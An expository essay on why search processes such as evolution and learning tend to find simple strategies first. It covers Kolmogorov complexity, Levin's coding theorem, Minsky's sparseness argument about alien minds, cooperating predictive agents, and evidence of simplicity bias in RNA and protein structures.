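# Why simple strategies are easier to evolve, and what simplicity tells us about unknown agents

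## What makes a strategy simple, and why simple ones might be found first

In game theory and the study of learning, a strategy is a rule that specifies what an agent does in every situation it can meet. Natural selection produces strategies by keeping the genetic variants that leave more offspring. Gradient descent, the usual way to train a neural network, produces them by changing the network's parameters in small steps that reduce its error. Both are search processes, which try variants and keep some of them. Researchers in several fields have argued that search processes tend to reach simple strategies before complicated ones. If that is right, the length of a strategy's description, or how hard it is to carry out, gives some indication of how often it turns up, and one could guess how an unknown agent behaves without knowing what it values.

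Suppose two agents meet who know nothing about each other. They will interact repeatedly, and each time, each can either give something up to help the other or decline. In a game of only ten rounds, a strategy has to fix a reply to each of 1,023 possible histories of the other agent's moves, so there are 2^1023 strategies, a number with 308 digits. Any useful guess about which ones the agents will use has to give some far more weight than others, and one proposal is to give more weight to simpler ones.

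Game theorists usually model such encounters as a prisoner's dilemma, where each of two players either cooperates or defects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* defines the game by four payoffs: T for defecting against a cooperator, R for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection and S for cooperating against a defector, with T > R > P > S. Common values are 5, 3, 1 and 0. In a single round, defection scores higher whatever the other player does, but two defectors get only 1 each, while two cooperators get 3 each. Repetition changes the problem because a player can respond to a defection in the next round. The best-known rule for the repeated game is tit for tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move.

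### Description length

We can measure how simple a strategy is by its description length, the number of bits it takes to write the strategy down in a stated language. For example, one small language for a game of 100 rounds has two kinds of description. A description that starts with 0 has three more bits for the opening move, the reply to cooperation and the reply to defection, where 1 means "cooperate" and 0 means "defect". Tit for tat is 0110, always cooperating is 0111 and always defecting is 0000. A description that starts with 1 has 100 more bits, which list the moves for all the rounds in order, whatever the other player does. A list picked by tossing a coin takes 101 bits to write down, compared with four for tit for tat.

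Perhaps a cleverer language could shorten the list. Kolmogorov complexity measures how short a description can get when it can be any computer program. *Exploring Simplicity Bias in 1D Dynamical Systems* (Dingle, Alaskandarani and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard definition of the Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of an object x as the length of the shortest program that produces x on a chosen universal computer and then halts. A universal computer can run any program that any other computer can run. A list that alternates between cooperation and defection fifty times has a short program, but a list of a hundred moves chosen by coin toss almost certainly doesn't. There are 2^100 lists of that length and fewer than 2^80 programs shorter than 80 bits, so fewer than one list in a million has a program that short. No general procedure can compute K, so in practice researchers use a rougher measure,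 such as the object's size after a standard program compresses it.

How simple a strategy is depends on which universal computer we choose. Suppose we change the small language so that a single 0 stands for one particular coin-toss list and every old description gets a 1 in front. That list now takes one bit, and tit for tat takes five. The new language is contrived, but the mathematics allows it.

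By the invariance theorem, the complexities that any two universal computers assign to an object differ by at most a constant, which is the same for every object. This is because a program for the second machine can run on the first if one puts an interpreter of fixed length in front of it. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, warns that this guarantee is limited. For two fixed machines, the difference per symbol vanishes as sequences get longer, but for a fixed sequence, the difference can be any size, depending on which machines one chooses. Strategies for simple games take only a few bits or a few dozen to describe, and an interpreter can easily be longer than that.

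The claim that tit for tat is simple is incomplete unless it specifies the language used to describe the strategy. For an agent produced by a search process such as evolution, a natural choice is the physical code that the process varied, such as a genome together with the machinery that reads it. Whether strategies that look short in English are also short in that code is an empirical question.

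We also have to decide whether to measure the complexity of the rule or of the moves it produces. Suppose a tit-for-tat player plays a hundred rounds against someone who tosses a coin for each move. Its moves will repeat the coin tosses one round late, so taken on their own they would typically have a complexity of nearly a hundred bits. Hernández-Orallo (2013), in *Complexity distribution of agent policies*, avoids this by measuring the policy, his word for a strategy. He treats a policy as a function from the whole history of an agent's actions, observations and rewards to its next action, and measures the Kolmogorov complexity of that function. Copying is then simple even when the thing copied is random. The measure also stays finite however long the game lasts, while a list of moves keeps growing.

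### Running cost

A short rule can take a lot of computation to follow. For example, this rule fits in a sentence: "Run every program of up to 50 bits for a thousand steps, find the shortest that reproduces the other player's moves so far, and play the best reply to it." There are about two quadrillion such programs, so a machine that does a billion steps a second would need about 71 years to make one move. The time, memory or energy an agent uses to carry out a strategy is therefore a separate quantity from the strategy's description length. *A note about the generalisation of the C-tests* (2014) points out that for very hard tasks there is always some very short policy that takes an enormous number of steps.

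The two quantities can pick out different strategies for the same task. Hernández-Orallo (2015), in *Universal Psychometrics Tasks*, gives sudoku as an example. The shortest program that solves the puzzles tries every way of filling the grid, while a program that solves them efficiently has to be longer. For the task of imitating what one has just seen, "copy the observation to the action" is the best strategy by both measures.

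He combines the two in a single score, the length of a policy in bits plus the binary logarithm of the number of steps it takes. This score reflects the work of finding the policy by trying programs from the shortest upwards. Finding a policy of L bits this way takes about 2^L trials, and if each trial takes S steps, the total work is 2^L × S, whose binary logarithm is L + log S. Doubling a policy's running time therefore adds as much to its score as lengthening its description by one bit. For the steps behind one move alone, the program-searching rule above gets about 61 points, while copying the last move takes a handful of steps and gets two or three.

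Hernández-Orallo intends this to measure the effort of any kind of search, whether "intellectual", "evolutionary" or "cultural", a division he takes from Alan Turing. That is a strong assumption, because natural selection does not go through programs in order of length. A measure based on that procedure applies to evolution only if something in the way variants arise has a similar effect.

### Random programs and Levin's theorem

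The most precise reason to expect such an effect is a theorem that the mathematician Leonid Levin proved in the 1970s. Feed a universal computer with random bits, as if a coin were writing the program, and let P(x) be the probability that the machine produces x. Levin's coding theorem, in the form that Dingle and colleagues give, is

P(x) = 2^(−K(x) + O(1)),

where O(1) stands for a term that stays within fixed limits whatever x is. (The theorem needs a machine on which no valid program is the beginning of another, so that the probabilities cannot add up to more than one.) Half of the theorem is easy to see. The shortest program for x has K(x) bits, and a coin writes exactly those bits with probability 2^(−K(x)), so P(x) is at least that large. The harder half is that all the longer programs for x, infinitely many of them, raise the total by no more than a constant factor.

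So if one strategy's shortest description is 20 bits shorter than another's, random programs produce it about 2^20 (roughly a million) times as often. This estimate ignores the bounded term, and a 20-bit difference in that term between the two strategies could cancel the advantage. This matters little for objects with complexities in the thousands of bits, but it is a serious problem for strategies as simple as tit for tat and its rivals. Hernández-Orallo lists among the limitations of his own method that the complexity of small objects depends on the reference machine.

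A bias towards individual simple strategies can coexist with many complicated agents, because there are far more complicated strategies than simple ones. If a description in the small language is written by tossing a coin, tit for tat comes up with probability 1/16 and any given list of a hundred moves with probability 2^(−101). But half of all descriptions start with 1, which marks a list of moves, so someone who meets an agent produced this way will face a list half the time. Dingle and colleagues say of their own results that a bias towards simple outputs does not by itself mean that typical outputs are simple.

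Their experiments also show that the bias towards simplicity depends on the process that turns random inputs into outputs. They used the logistic map, which repeatedly replaces a number x between 0 and 1 by μx(1 − x), and recorded 25 successive values, writing 1 for each value of at least 0.5 and 0 otherwise. When they drew both μ and the starting value at random, with μ anywhere from 0 to 4, the probability of a pattern fell exponentially as its estimated complexity rose. When they held μ at 4, where almost every starting value leads to chaos, the patterns were about equally probable, so the bias disappeared. The average estimated complexity was then 16.4 bits, compared with 16.2 for coin tosses and 3.4 when μ was random. The Bernoulli map and the tent map also showed no bias towards simplicity, although all three maps are very easy to write down.

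Hernández-Orallo proves a counterpart of Levin's theorem for agents. Each policy gets a prior weight proportional to 2^(−K), where K is its complexity in bits. If the shortest best policy has complexity K*, sampling at most about 2^(K*) policies from this prior is enough for an even chance of drawing a best policy. That is about a thousand draws if K* is 10 bits and a billion if it is 30.

Hernández-Orallo tested his measure in an artificial world: a ring of 21 cells, each holding a 0 or a 1, which a fixed rule updates at every step. An agent sits on one cell, sees that cell and its two neighbours, can move or change the cell's content, and receives more reward the more 1s are near it. He generated 1,900 agent programs at random in a language of six instructions and ran each for 300 steps, under four different update rules. The correlation between complexity and reward was close to zero,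 between 0.03 and 0.17. Simple programs did not do better, so if a search found one, it would have to be because simple programs are easier to find.

Sample size also mattered. In a version where the programs acted one after another on the same ring, the best of 1,900 programs under one of the rules scored 0.74 and had an estimated complexity of 7, on a scale up to 20. With 9,500 programs, the best score was 0.81, at a complexity of 15. This was only one of four cases, and under two of the other rules the complexity of the best program did not change. Still, it suggests that a search could find simple strategies first and end up with more complex ones.

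### The argument in four claims

The case for expecting simple strategies from unknown agents is really several arguments, which people often run together. Taken apart, it has four claims:

1. Simple strategies arrive more often, because random variation produces them more frequently than complex ones.
2. Simple strategies lie fewer steps from the point where a search starts.
3. Simple strategies cost less to run.
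4. Search processes with these tendencies produced the unknown agents whose behaviour one wants to predict.

Arrival here means the first appearance of a strategy as a variant, before selection acts on it, and retention means its spread and survival afterwards. The claims about frequency and distance concern arrival, while the claim about the resources needed to run a strategy concerns retention. The claim about origins connects whatever is true of search processes to the agent one has met, and is not specific to arrival or retention. Any of these claims can be false while the others hold.

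Levin's theorem implies that simple outputs are more frequent only for random programs on a universal computer. Genomes and neural networks do not run on universal computers. For less powerful input-output maps, the theory gives only an upper limit on the probability of a complex output, so simple outputs can also be rare. Researchers therefore have to check whether random mutations or random parameters favour simple results in each kind of system.

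Distance matters because most real searches modify what they already have. Hernández-Orallo sketches a graph in which each policy is a string of bits labelled with the reward it earns, and two strings are connected if adding or removing one bit turns one into the other. The search moves towards higher rewards, so the difficulty of reaching a policy might be measured by the length of the shortest path along which the reward never falls. He does not settle on that or any other measure, because there are endless ways to search such a graph and the results depend on how the policies are written down.

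The small language has the same problem. If each mutation flips one bit, tit for tat (0110) is one mutation from always cooperating (0111) and two from always defecting (0000). Among players who always defect, one route to tit for tat goes through 0100, which cooperates once and then defects forever, so it loses a little on its first move. The other goes through 0010, which defects first and copies after that, so it earns exactly what its neighbours earn. Both routes take two mutations, but selection acts against the intermediate strategy only on the first. The claim about distance therefore depends on retention, because a search can build only on intermediate variants that survive. Even some very short rules have no intermediate version that earns anything, such as parity functions, which return whether a count is odd or even.

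Once a strategy exists and has to compete, the resources needed to run it start to matter. Biologists call a strategy evolutionarily stable if no rare mutant can displace it once nearly everyone uses it. Suppose a population plays tit for tat with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. A mutant that always defects gets 5 once and 1 in every later round, while its neighbours get 3 in every round, so it falls behind if the chance of a further round is above one half. A mutant that alternates between defection and cooperation falls behind only if that chance is above two thirds. The Ford School of Public Policy's *Robert Axelrod on the evolution of cooperation* summarizes the 1981 result of the political scientist Robert Axelrod and the biologist William Hamilton as showing that tit for tat, "the simplest of strategies", is evolutionarily stable.

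Always defecting is simpler than tit for tat, since it takes no memory. A mutant that always cooperates earns as much among tit-for-tat players as they do, so selection does not remove it, and tit for tat is stable only in the sense that no rare mutant does better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that two players who always defect are also in equilibrium, meaning that neither gains by changing strategy alone, and that by the folk theorem there are equilibria with any frequency of mutual cooperation from never to always. We therefore can't predict the strategy from payoffs alone. A small penalty for using memory or computing time could break such ties in favour of the rule that uses less, which is why the claim about resource use is interesting.

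A general preference for strategies that need little computation could also be outweighed by the value of accuracy. In one of the tasks in *Universal Psychometrics Tasks*, an agent has to choose the panel with fewer dots. It can do so without counting, by sampling random points and comparing how dark the panels are. Hernández-Orallo's program scored about 0.75 with ten points per panel and about 0.87 with a hundred. Whether the better score is worth roughly ten times the work depends on the consequences of an error and the resources a computation uses, so we can't decide from the general preference alone.

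The claim about origins needs more care, because an agent may owe its strategy to a designer who worked it out on purpose, or may have copied it from someone else. Copying is itself a short rule. In another of Hernández-Orallo's tasks, an agent has to output a long fixed text, and once it has seen the text in an earlier trial, the shortest policy is to repeat it, however complicated it is. A search process can likewise find a short policy such as "learn from the examples", and an agent that follows it can pick up habits from its surroundings that would take thousands of bits to write down. A stranger would then have to deal with complicated behaviour even though the rule that evolution found was simple.

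## Small Turing machines and Minsky's argument about alien minds

Marvin Minsky, a founder of artificial intelligence research, applied this kind of reasoning to aliens. In *Communication with Alien Intelligence* (1985), he argued that humans and aliens will be able to converse because they will think in similar ways. He gave two reasons for this similarity. Every evolving mind has to manage limited space, time and materials, and some ideas are so much simpler than anything else with the same use that every search will come across them. He based the second claim partly on an experiment with very small computers.

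### A census of small machines

A Turing machine, which Alan Turing described in 1936, is a minimal model of a computer. It has a long tape of cells, a head that sits on one cell, and a fixed number of internal states. In the simplest kind, each cell is either white or black. At each step the machine reads the colour under its head, and a table of rules gives the colour to write, the direction to move (one cell left or right) and the state to enter next. For example, a machine with one state might have the rules "on white, write black and move right" and "on black, leave it black and move right". On an all-white tape, it draws a black row that grows by one cell at every step, forever.

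A Turing machine with s states and k colours needs a rule for each of the ks combinations of state and colour. Each rule picks one of k colours, one of s states and one of two directions, so it has 2ks possibilities. Stephen Wolfram therefore gives the number of machines as (2ks)^(ks) in *P vs. NP and the Difficulty of Computation*. With two colours, there are 16 machines with one state, 4,096 with two, about three million with three and more than four billion with four.

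Minsky set out to explore all possible machines, and with his student Daniel Bobrow he got through the first few thousand. Some stopped, many erased their input, and most got stuck repeating the same steps. The few that did anything interesting all lengthened a string of symbols by one, over and over. Minsky named these A-machines and regarded them as the seeds of arithmetic. He thought that a "B-machine", which counted in a similar but not identical way, would have to be much more complicated, so a mind would be unlikely to think of one before finding many A-machines.

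According to Wolfram Science's *History [of Turing machines]*, Minsky and others studied all 4,096 machines with two states and two colours around 1961, which is probably the same experiment. They saw repetitive and nested patterns, but didn't look at enough machines to find the more complex behaviour that appears with a few more states. Among machines that eventually stop, the longest run from a blank tape is 6 steps with two states and 107 with four, and one machine with five states runs for 47,176,870 steps. Because the search ended before reaching any B-machine, we can't use it to judge how much more complicated the first one is.

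### The sparseness principle

Minsky summed up his finding as the sparseness principle: if two fairly simple processes give similar results, the results will usually be exactly the same. He reasoned that a short set of rules can have a vast number of consequences, but there are few short sets of rules. So if we slightly change what a short program produces, usually no short program produces the altered version.

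Suppose a program of fewer than 20 bits prints a row of 1,000 black and white cells. About 167 million other rows differ from it in one, two or three cells. Only about a million programs are shorter than 20 bits, so more than 99% of these rows have no program that short. But they still aren't very complicated, because we can print any of them by running the original program and then changing up to three cells, which takes about 30 extra bits to specify.

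Minsky made a stronger claim about arithmetic, that anything resembling it is either identical to it or "unthinkably complicated and arbitrary". His reason was that a change to one number affects all the others. If we leave out the number 4, for example, then 2 + 2 has to equal something else, say 5. Then 5, 7 and 9 become even, and once everything is consistent again, we have only renamed the numbers. If we treat 139 and 145 as the same number, then 6 has to equal 0, and 4 + 5 has to equal 3.

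Minsky dismissed systems of this last kind as useless for keeping track of real things. But clocks count this way, and a counter with a fixed number of states must either return to zero or stop at some largest number. Clock arithmetic is similar to ordinary arithmetic but not identical, and it is, if anything, easier to carry out.

As a schoolboy, Minsky also spent days trying to invent numbers with three signs instead of plus and minus. He gave up, and later wrote, wrongly, that no such arithmetic exists. You can build one from three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart, by letting equal amounts of all three cancel, as +1 and −1 do, and multiplying signs by adding their angles. This gives the complex numbers, which Minsky mentioned as a system with four signs. The example arguably helps his broader case, because the seemingly new system is a familiar one.

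Wolfram's census of the 4,096 two-state machines is a more direct test. He gave each machine whole numbers in binary and read off the number left on the tape when it stopped. The machines compute 350 different functions, 189 of which give an answer for every input. The most common of these, computed by 299 machines, returns the input unchanged. It is also about the simplest function there is, as Levin's coding theorem would suggest, although these machines are far from universal. However, 105 of the 189 functions come from only one machine each. This is much more variety than Minsky reported, though Wolfram used his own conventions for input and output, and Minsky didn't define "interesting".

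Some of Wolfram's machines also give the same answers for every input up to 26 but differ at 27, where one returns 24 and the others return 0. If the sparseness principle is right, such simple processes should rarely produce similar but not identical results.

### Objects, causes and goals

Arithmetic was the only example Minsky worked out, but he suspected that ideas about objects, causes and goals are isolated in the same way. His main argument for these was about scarce resources. A scene with 50 features has about a quadrillion subsets of features, so a mind with no way of grouping the features would never see the same thing twice and couldn't learn from experience. If it divides the scene into objects, it can reuse what it knows about each one.

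A mind also needs to find features that predict what its actions will bring about, which is hopeless if it must track every combination of small influences. Minsky thought this was why people look for causes even where there are none, as when we say "it" will rain. His account of goals drew on the General Problem Solver, a theory Allen Newell and Herbert Simon developed in the late 1950s, in which a problem-solver makes progress by replacing a hard problem with easier ones. He saw no way to prove that every intelligent problem-solver must do this, but he knew of no other idea as powerful.

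Aliens must also have evolved, and Minsky held that any evolution has to start with combinations of relatively simple things because anything else would be hopelessly inefficient. So whatever they want, they will have come across counting early on, and they will think in terms of objects, causes and goals. Minsky expected this to support the approach of the mathematician Hans Freudenthal, whose artificial language Lincos starts with elementary mathematics and builds up to social behaviour. Minsky thought we might also be able to discuss arrangements for trade with aliens.

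Having the concept of a goal doesn't commit an agent to any particular goal, though. Two players can count, plan and understand each other's payoffs, and still defect. Minsky gave reasons to expect a shared vocabulary, but he assumed that the aliens would be "motivated to cooperate".

Minsky also called his arguments "very weak" and said they might apply only to fairly early stages of mental evolution, when beings are still concerned with survival and controlling the physical world. We might not understand what more advanced aliens care about, although he hoped they would still keep accounts of space and time that we could recognize. He also warned that introspection is a poor guide to which ideas are simple. Standing on two feet feels easy to us only because we have complex machinery for it, and some aliens might find it astonishing.

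### From the census to evolution

Minsky and Bobrow went through machines roughly in order of size and noted the ones that interested them. Natural selection, by contrast, works on organisms that already exist, and these gain nothing from a mechanism that lengthens a string forever. Given a ten-digit binary number, two of Wolfram's machines can work like a counter for up to 4,093 steps and then return the same number, which is even less useful. Selection will retain counting only if it is connected to something that matters to the organism, such as the number of rivals nearby, and we can't work out from a list of machines how many mutations that connection would take.

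Minsky's point about efficiency is plausible, but it only implies that evolution has to build on small pieces, which could still differ from one planet to another. Which pieces come first depends on the machinery, and a Turing machine's tape favors counting. Of the 16 one-state machines, 8 only lengthen a row of marks on a blank tape, because they move along it and leave a mark at each step. A network of chemical reactions has no tape, so there is no obvious reason for it to start with the same operation. Minsky also cited AM, a program by Douglas Lenat that discovered many principles of arithmetic, but Lenat had supplied it with concepts about sets and rules of thumb for deciding what was worth pursuing.

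Arithmetic is also an unusually favourable example. The small language from the previous section has eight strategies of four bits each, some of which differ by only one bit. They include tit for tat, always cooperating, always defecting and a rule that does the opposite of the other player's last move. Minsky accepted that sparseness has to fail once things are complicated enough to have many variations, but for strategies it fails among the simplest ones. A census of strategies would be more relevant here than a census of calculating machines. *Games between Programs* (Wolfram, 2026) provides a setting for one by treating each strategy in a repeated game as a small program that takes the past moves as its input.

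Evolutionary theory also supports predictions about aliens without relying on simplicity. Natural selection occurs on any planet, and with any chemistry, wherever things copy themselves, the copies inherit differences, and those differences affect how many further copies they leave. We know of no other process that produces the appearance of design without a designer. An alien more complex than a replicating molecule must therefore have gone through natural selection, unless it was made by something that did.

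On Earth, the big increases in complexity came from a few transitions in which units that had reproduced on their own began to reproduce only as parts of a larger whole. Genes joined into genomes, and cells into bodies. Such cooperation requires the parts to have almost perfectly aligned evolutionary interests. A person's cells have such interests because they all descend from one fertilized egg and so share their genes. Complex aliens would probably also consist of parts within parts, with something that keeps the parts from competing, but they could be eyeless and made of silicon.

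This argument needs no assumption about which variants arise first, so it avoids the weakest step in Minsky's. But it predicts cooperation between the parts of one organism, which succeed or fail together. A visitor from another planet does not depend on our survival in this way.

### Agents that weight each other by program length

Minsky's argument was about how simplicity affects the search that produces minds. An agent can also favor simplicity in its beliefs about others. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) studies idealized agents that do this. Each hypothesis an agent considers is a program for a whole universe, and the program generates both the agent's actions and its observations. The hypothesis starts with a weight of 2^(−K), where K is the program's Kolmogorov complexity, and the agent updates the weights as it acts and observes.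 Because the agent is part of the universe, its own actions are evidence about which universe it is in.

Such an agent tends to expect others to resemble it. If its policy π has parts in common with its environment ν, which includes the other agents, a single program can describe both more briefly than two separate programs can. Meulemans and colleagues measure the similarity as roughly K(π) + K(ν) − K(λ), plus a constant, where λ is the universe that contains both. They prove that under this weighting an agent's policy always carries some information about its environment, whichever universal computer defines K. They mention that real agents can become similar through a common origin, like organisms that share genes or AI systems built from the same base model, or by arriving separately at the same solution, as Minsky expected of humans and aliens.

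The cooperation result concerns a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which the agents care only about the current round. A lone defector gets 3, mutual cooperators get 2 each, mutual defectors get 1 each and a lone cooperator gets 0. Each agent starts with a probability α that the other is an identical copy of itself, and otherwise assumes that the other's policy is an independent random draw. Although neither knows it at first, the two agents are identical, with the same beliefs and the same way of breaking ties, so they always make the same move.

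The agents follow evidential decision theory, which means they treat their own choice as evidence about the outcome and pick the action with the highest expected payoff given that evidence. If an agent thinks it is facing a copy of itself, its cooperation is good evidence that the other will cooperate. With these payoffs, cooperating becomes the better choice once the agent is more than 50% confident that the other is a copy. Its confidence grows each time their moves match, because a copy is certain to match and an independent player isn't.

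Let m_k be the probability that a randomly drawn policy defects in all of the first k rounds against a player who also defects. After k rounds of mutual defection, the probability of facing a copy is

α / (α + (1 − α)m_k),

which is above one half when α > m_k/(1 + m_k). For example, suppose α is 0.15 and m_k starts at 1 and halves in each of the first three rounds. The agent's confidence then rises from 15% to 26%, 41% and 59%, so both agents defect three times and cooperate from the fourth round on.

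If α is too small, the agents always defect, because the probability m_k can't fall below the share of random policies that keep defecting forever against a defector. If that share is a quarter, this happens when α is 0.2 or less. A preference for simplicity can make this worse, because always defecting is one of the shortest policies and so gets a lot of weight.

Meulemans and colleagues think that simplicity also favours a large α, because describing two identical agents takes roughly half as many bits as describing two different ones. This may not follow. If each agent takes 100 bits to describe, a universe with two copies of one agent gets about 2^100 times the weight of a universe with one particular pair of different agents. But the second agent could be any of up to 2^100 different agents, and the combined weight of those universes can cancel the advantage. Then α depends on how many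 bits it takes to specify that the second agent is the same as the first. That may be only a few bits, and the number varies with the choice of universal computer.

The general theory also has requirements that no real agent could meet. Its agents are incomputable, and to predict one another consistently they must all consult the same oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions no program can. The prisoner's dilemma example requires less, but its result is for two agents that really are copies. If the other player were a stranger that always defects, its moves would match the agent's for the first three rounds, and in the fourth the agent would cooperate and get nothing. The agent could then tell from the mismatch that the other player was not a copy, and would go back to defecting.

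## Protein complexes, RNA and why random mutation produces simple shapes

The agents in that model favour short programs by assumption, but researchers can measure whether random variation in nature favours simple things. Their best data come from molecules. A genotype is an organism's genetic sequence, and a phenotype is what the sequence produces, such as the shape of a molecule. The genotype-phenotype map specifies which phenotype each genotype produces. Mutations change the genotype, but selection acts on the phenotype, so the map determines which variants are available to selection.

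RNA is a chain of chemical units called bases, of which there are four kinds. It folds up because some bases pair with others, and a computer can predict the pattern of pairs, known as the secondary structure, from the sequence. *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs* (Dingle, Camargo and Louis, 2018) estimates that there are about 10^33 sequences of 55 bases and about 10^13 structures they can form. That is an average of about 10^20 sequences per structure, but fewer than 0.1% of the structures account for half of the sequences.

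### Why simple phenotypes have more genotypes

Suppose a genome has L positions, each with k possible letters, and a phenotype depends on only c of them. The other positions can hold any letter, so k^(L − c) genotypes produce this phenotype, a share of k^(−c) of the total. Each further position that a phenotype depends on divides its share by k. For example, if a genome is 101 random bits in the small language for strategies, and nothing reads the bits after a complete description, then 2^97 genomes produce tit for tat and only one produces any given list of a hundred moves.

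Repeating the same part is one way to build a shape with fewer instructions. A ring of six identical proteins needs only one kind of protein with two matching patches, so that the front of each sticks to the back of the next. An irregular cluster of six needs more kinds of patch, and mutation has to produce all of them.

In *Bias in the arrival of variation can dominate over natural selection* (2024), Martin, Camargo and Louis tested this reasoning on biomorphs, the branching stick figures that Richard Dawkins used in *The Blind Watchmaker* to demonstrate the power of selection. A biomorph has nine genes, each a whole number. Eight set the lines, and the ninth sets the number of rounds of branching. If there are few rounds, some lines never get drawn, so their genes can take any value without changing the figure. In a simplified version of the model, a figure with one round has about 1.6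 million genotypes, one with two rounds has about 34,000, one with three has 686, and one with five or more has two.

Martin and colleagues then drew the figures for all 46 million genotypes in their range on a grid of 30 by 30 pixels, and found 9.8 million different ones. No complex figure was common, though some simple figures were rare. The same pattern appeared when they held the ninth gene fixed, so undrawn lines aren't its only cause.

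### An upper limit on the probability of complex phenotypes

Levin's coding theorem doesn't cover maps like RNA folding, so Dingle, Camargo and Louis derived a weaker result for them. Suppose we already know the map. We can run every input through it, list the outputs with their probabilities, and give the shortest code words to the most probable outputs, much as Morse code gives a single dot to the letter E. An output with probability P then needs a code word of about log2(1/P) bits, so every probable output has a short description for someone who knows the map. If the map itself is simple, we can add it to the description at little extra length. It follows that a complex output can't be probable:

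P(p) ≤ 2^(−aK̃(p) − b).

Here P(p) is the probability that a random genotype produces phenotype p, and K̃(p) is an estimate of the phenotype's complexity, usually from a compression program. The constants a and b depend on the map but not on the phenotype, and a is positive. For RNA of 55 bases, a is 0.32, so ten more units of estimated complexity lower the limit by a factor of about nine. In Levin's theorem, ten more bits lower it by a factor of about a thousand.

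The formula gives only an upper limit on a phenotype's probability. A phenotype with a short description may still be rare, because the map may have no way to use that description. Rare simple phenotypes account for little of the total probability, though. According to *Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs* (Dingle, Pérez and Louis, 2020), the inputs that produce outputs with probabilities far below the limit are unusually simple, and few inputs are that simple.

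The derivation also requires many outputs, far more inputs than outputs, and a nonlinear map that doesn't produce many outputs that look random but have a short program, like the digits of π. Most importantly, the map must be simple. To show why, Dingle and colleagues built a complex map that multiplies a string of 32 bits by a table of 1,024 random entries, each +1 or −1, and turns each result into a 0 or a 1 according to its sign. More than half of the inputs produced fewer than 0.1% of the outputs, but an output's probability was unrelated to its complexity. Evolution could likewise be strongly biased towards phenotypes that are no simpler than the rest.

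### Evidence from proteins and RNA

Proteins often stick together to form complexes. In *Symmetry and simplicity spontaneously emerge from the algorithmic nature of evolution*, Johnston, Dingle and colleagues (2022) analysed 34,287 complexes from the Protein Data Bank, a public collection of known structures. They sorted the complexes into 120 patterns of bonding and measured each pattern's complexity by the smallest number of different sticky patches, or interfaces, that could assemble it. Among complexes of six proteins, the common patterns needed few interfaces, and the complexes were far more symmetric than the full set of possible six-protein patterns.

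Selection could have caused this if, for example, symmetric complexes are more stable. The database is also not a random sample of nature, since it contains only the complexes that biologists chose to study and managed to work out. So Johnston and colleagues simulated evolution in a model where symmetry has no advantage and square tiles stand for proteins. A genome lists up to 16 kinds of tile with an interface on each side, and tiles attach one at a time until no free side can bind. A genome had the highest fitness if it made a shape of exactly 16 tiles, whatever the shape looked like, and zero fitness if the shape grew too large or came out differently each time.

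There are 13,079,255 shapes with 16 tiles, and only 17 of them look the same after a quarter turn. These 17 made up about 30% of the shapes that took over the simulated populations.

All 16-tile shapes were equally fit, so selection didn't favour symmetry directly. It could still have favoured symmetry indirectly, because a shape with many genotypes loses fewer offspring to harmful mutations. But when Johnston and colleagues drew 100 million genomes at random, with no selection, the frequencies of 16-tile shapes closely matched those from the evolving populations. Symmetric shapes are therefore probably common mainly because mutation produces them more often, not because selection retains them. The frequencies of real protein complexes also fell with complexity at about the same rate as in the model, although Johnston and colleagues suspect the close match is partly luck because the model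 is so crude.

RNA allows a more direct comparison, because we can fold random sequences on a computer and compare their structures with those found in nature. For chains of 30 bases, Johnston and colleagues compared random sequences with 40,554 natural ones, taken from a database of RNA that has a function in the cell other than coding for proteins. The natural sequences folded into 17,603 of about three million possible structures, and the correlation between a structure's frequency among natural sequences and among random ones was 0.71. Longer chains hardly ever share an exact structure, so for chains of 100 bases the researchers grouped structures by broad shape. The correlation was then 0.92, though with only 932 natural sequences and 16 shapes.

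Martin and colleagues cite a stronger result for RNA chains of 126 bases. About 10^12 broad shapes are possible, and the 68 that biologists have found in nature are all among the 96 that random sequences produce most often.

Selection still mattered, because a random sequence is unlikely to do the job of a natural one even if it has the same shape. But selection could act on only a tiny fraction of the possible shapes. *Phenotype Bias Determines How Natural RNA Structures Occupy the Morphospace* (Dingle, Ghaddar and colleagues, 2022) reports an estimate that, for RNA 100 bases long, the most common structure is more than 10^50 times as frequent as the rarest. No population is large enough to produce the rarest ones by chance.

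### The arrival of the frequent

A phenotype that many genotypes produce can take over a population before a rarer, fitter one has appeared. *The Arrival of the Frequent* (Schaper and Louis, 2014) gave this effect its name. The average time before a phenotype first appears is roughly inversely proportional to its frequency among genotypes, so differences of many orders of magnitude in frequency can easily outweigh ordinary differences in fitness.

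Martin and colleagues simulated a population of 500 biomorphs that all start with the same figure. Only two other figures can survive, both fitter than the first. About one mutation in 100 produces the common alternative and about one in 5,000 produces the rare one, which is the fitter of the two. The population has 0.45 mutations per generation, so the common figure appears about once every 230 generations and the rare one about once every 12,000. Even a useful mutant often dies out by chance, but the common figure has many more opportunities to spread. For all the fitness values they tried, the rare figure was unlikely to take over first, because higher fitness helps a figure only after it has appeared.

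The simulation shows which figure takes over first, which need not be the one that lasts. In this case, no single mutation leads from the common figure to the rare, fitter one. The population would have to go back through the starting figure, which is less fit than the common one, so selection makes this unlikely. If a single mutation could turn the common figure into the rare one, the rare one would probably replace it eventually.

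Which figures mutation produces also depends on where the population starts. From one figure that Martin and colleagues examined, a single mutation could reach only 261 of the nearly ten million others. Figures produced by more genotypes tended to be easier to reach, but a figure's frequency among all genotypes is a poor guide to whether it will appear if it is too many mutations away.

### Symmetry and simplicity

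Ocklenburg and Mundorf responded to the work on protein complexes by pointing out that asymmetry may have advantages in brains. Johnston, Dingle and colleagues (2022), in *Reply to Ocklenburg and Mundorf*, accepted this and said that asymmetric structures are common in biology at every scale. They also distinguished symmetry from simplicity, since lungs and blood vessels can grow by repeating a simple branching procedure without being symmetric.

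They made two predictions about how simplicity bias and selection interact: earlier forms should be simpler than later ones, and random mutations should tend to make structures simpler. Mouse teeth provide some evidence for the second prediction, because more complex tooth shapes require coordinated changes in several developmental pathways. But both predictions are fairly weak tests of simplicity bias. Life presumably began with simple forms, so later ones had more room to become complex whatever the bias in mutation. And a random change to a complicated structure often just breaks part of it.

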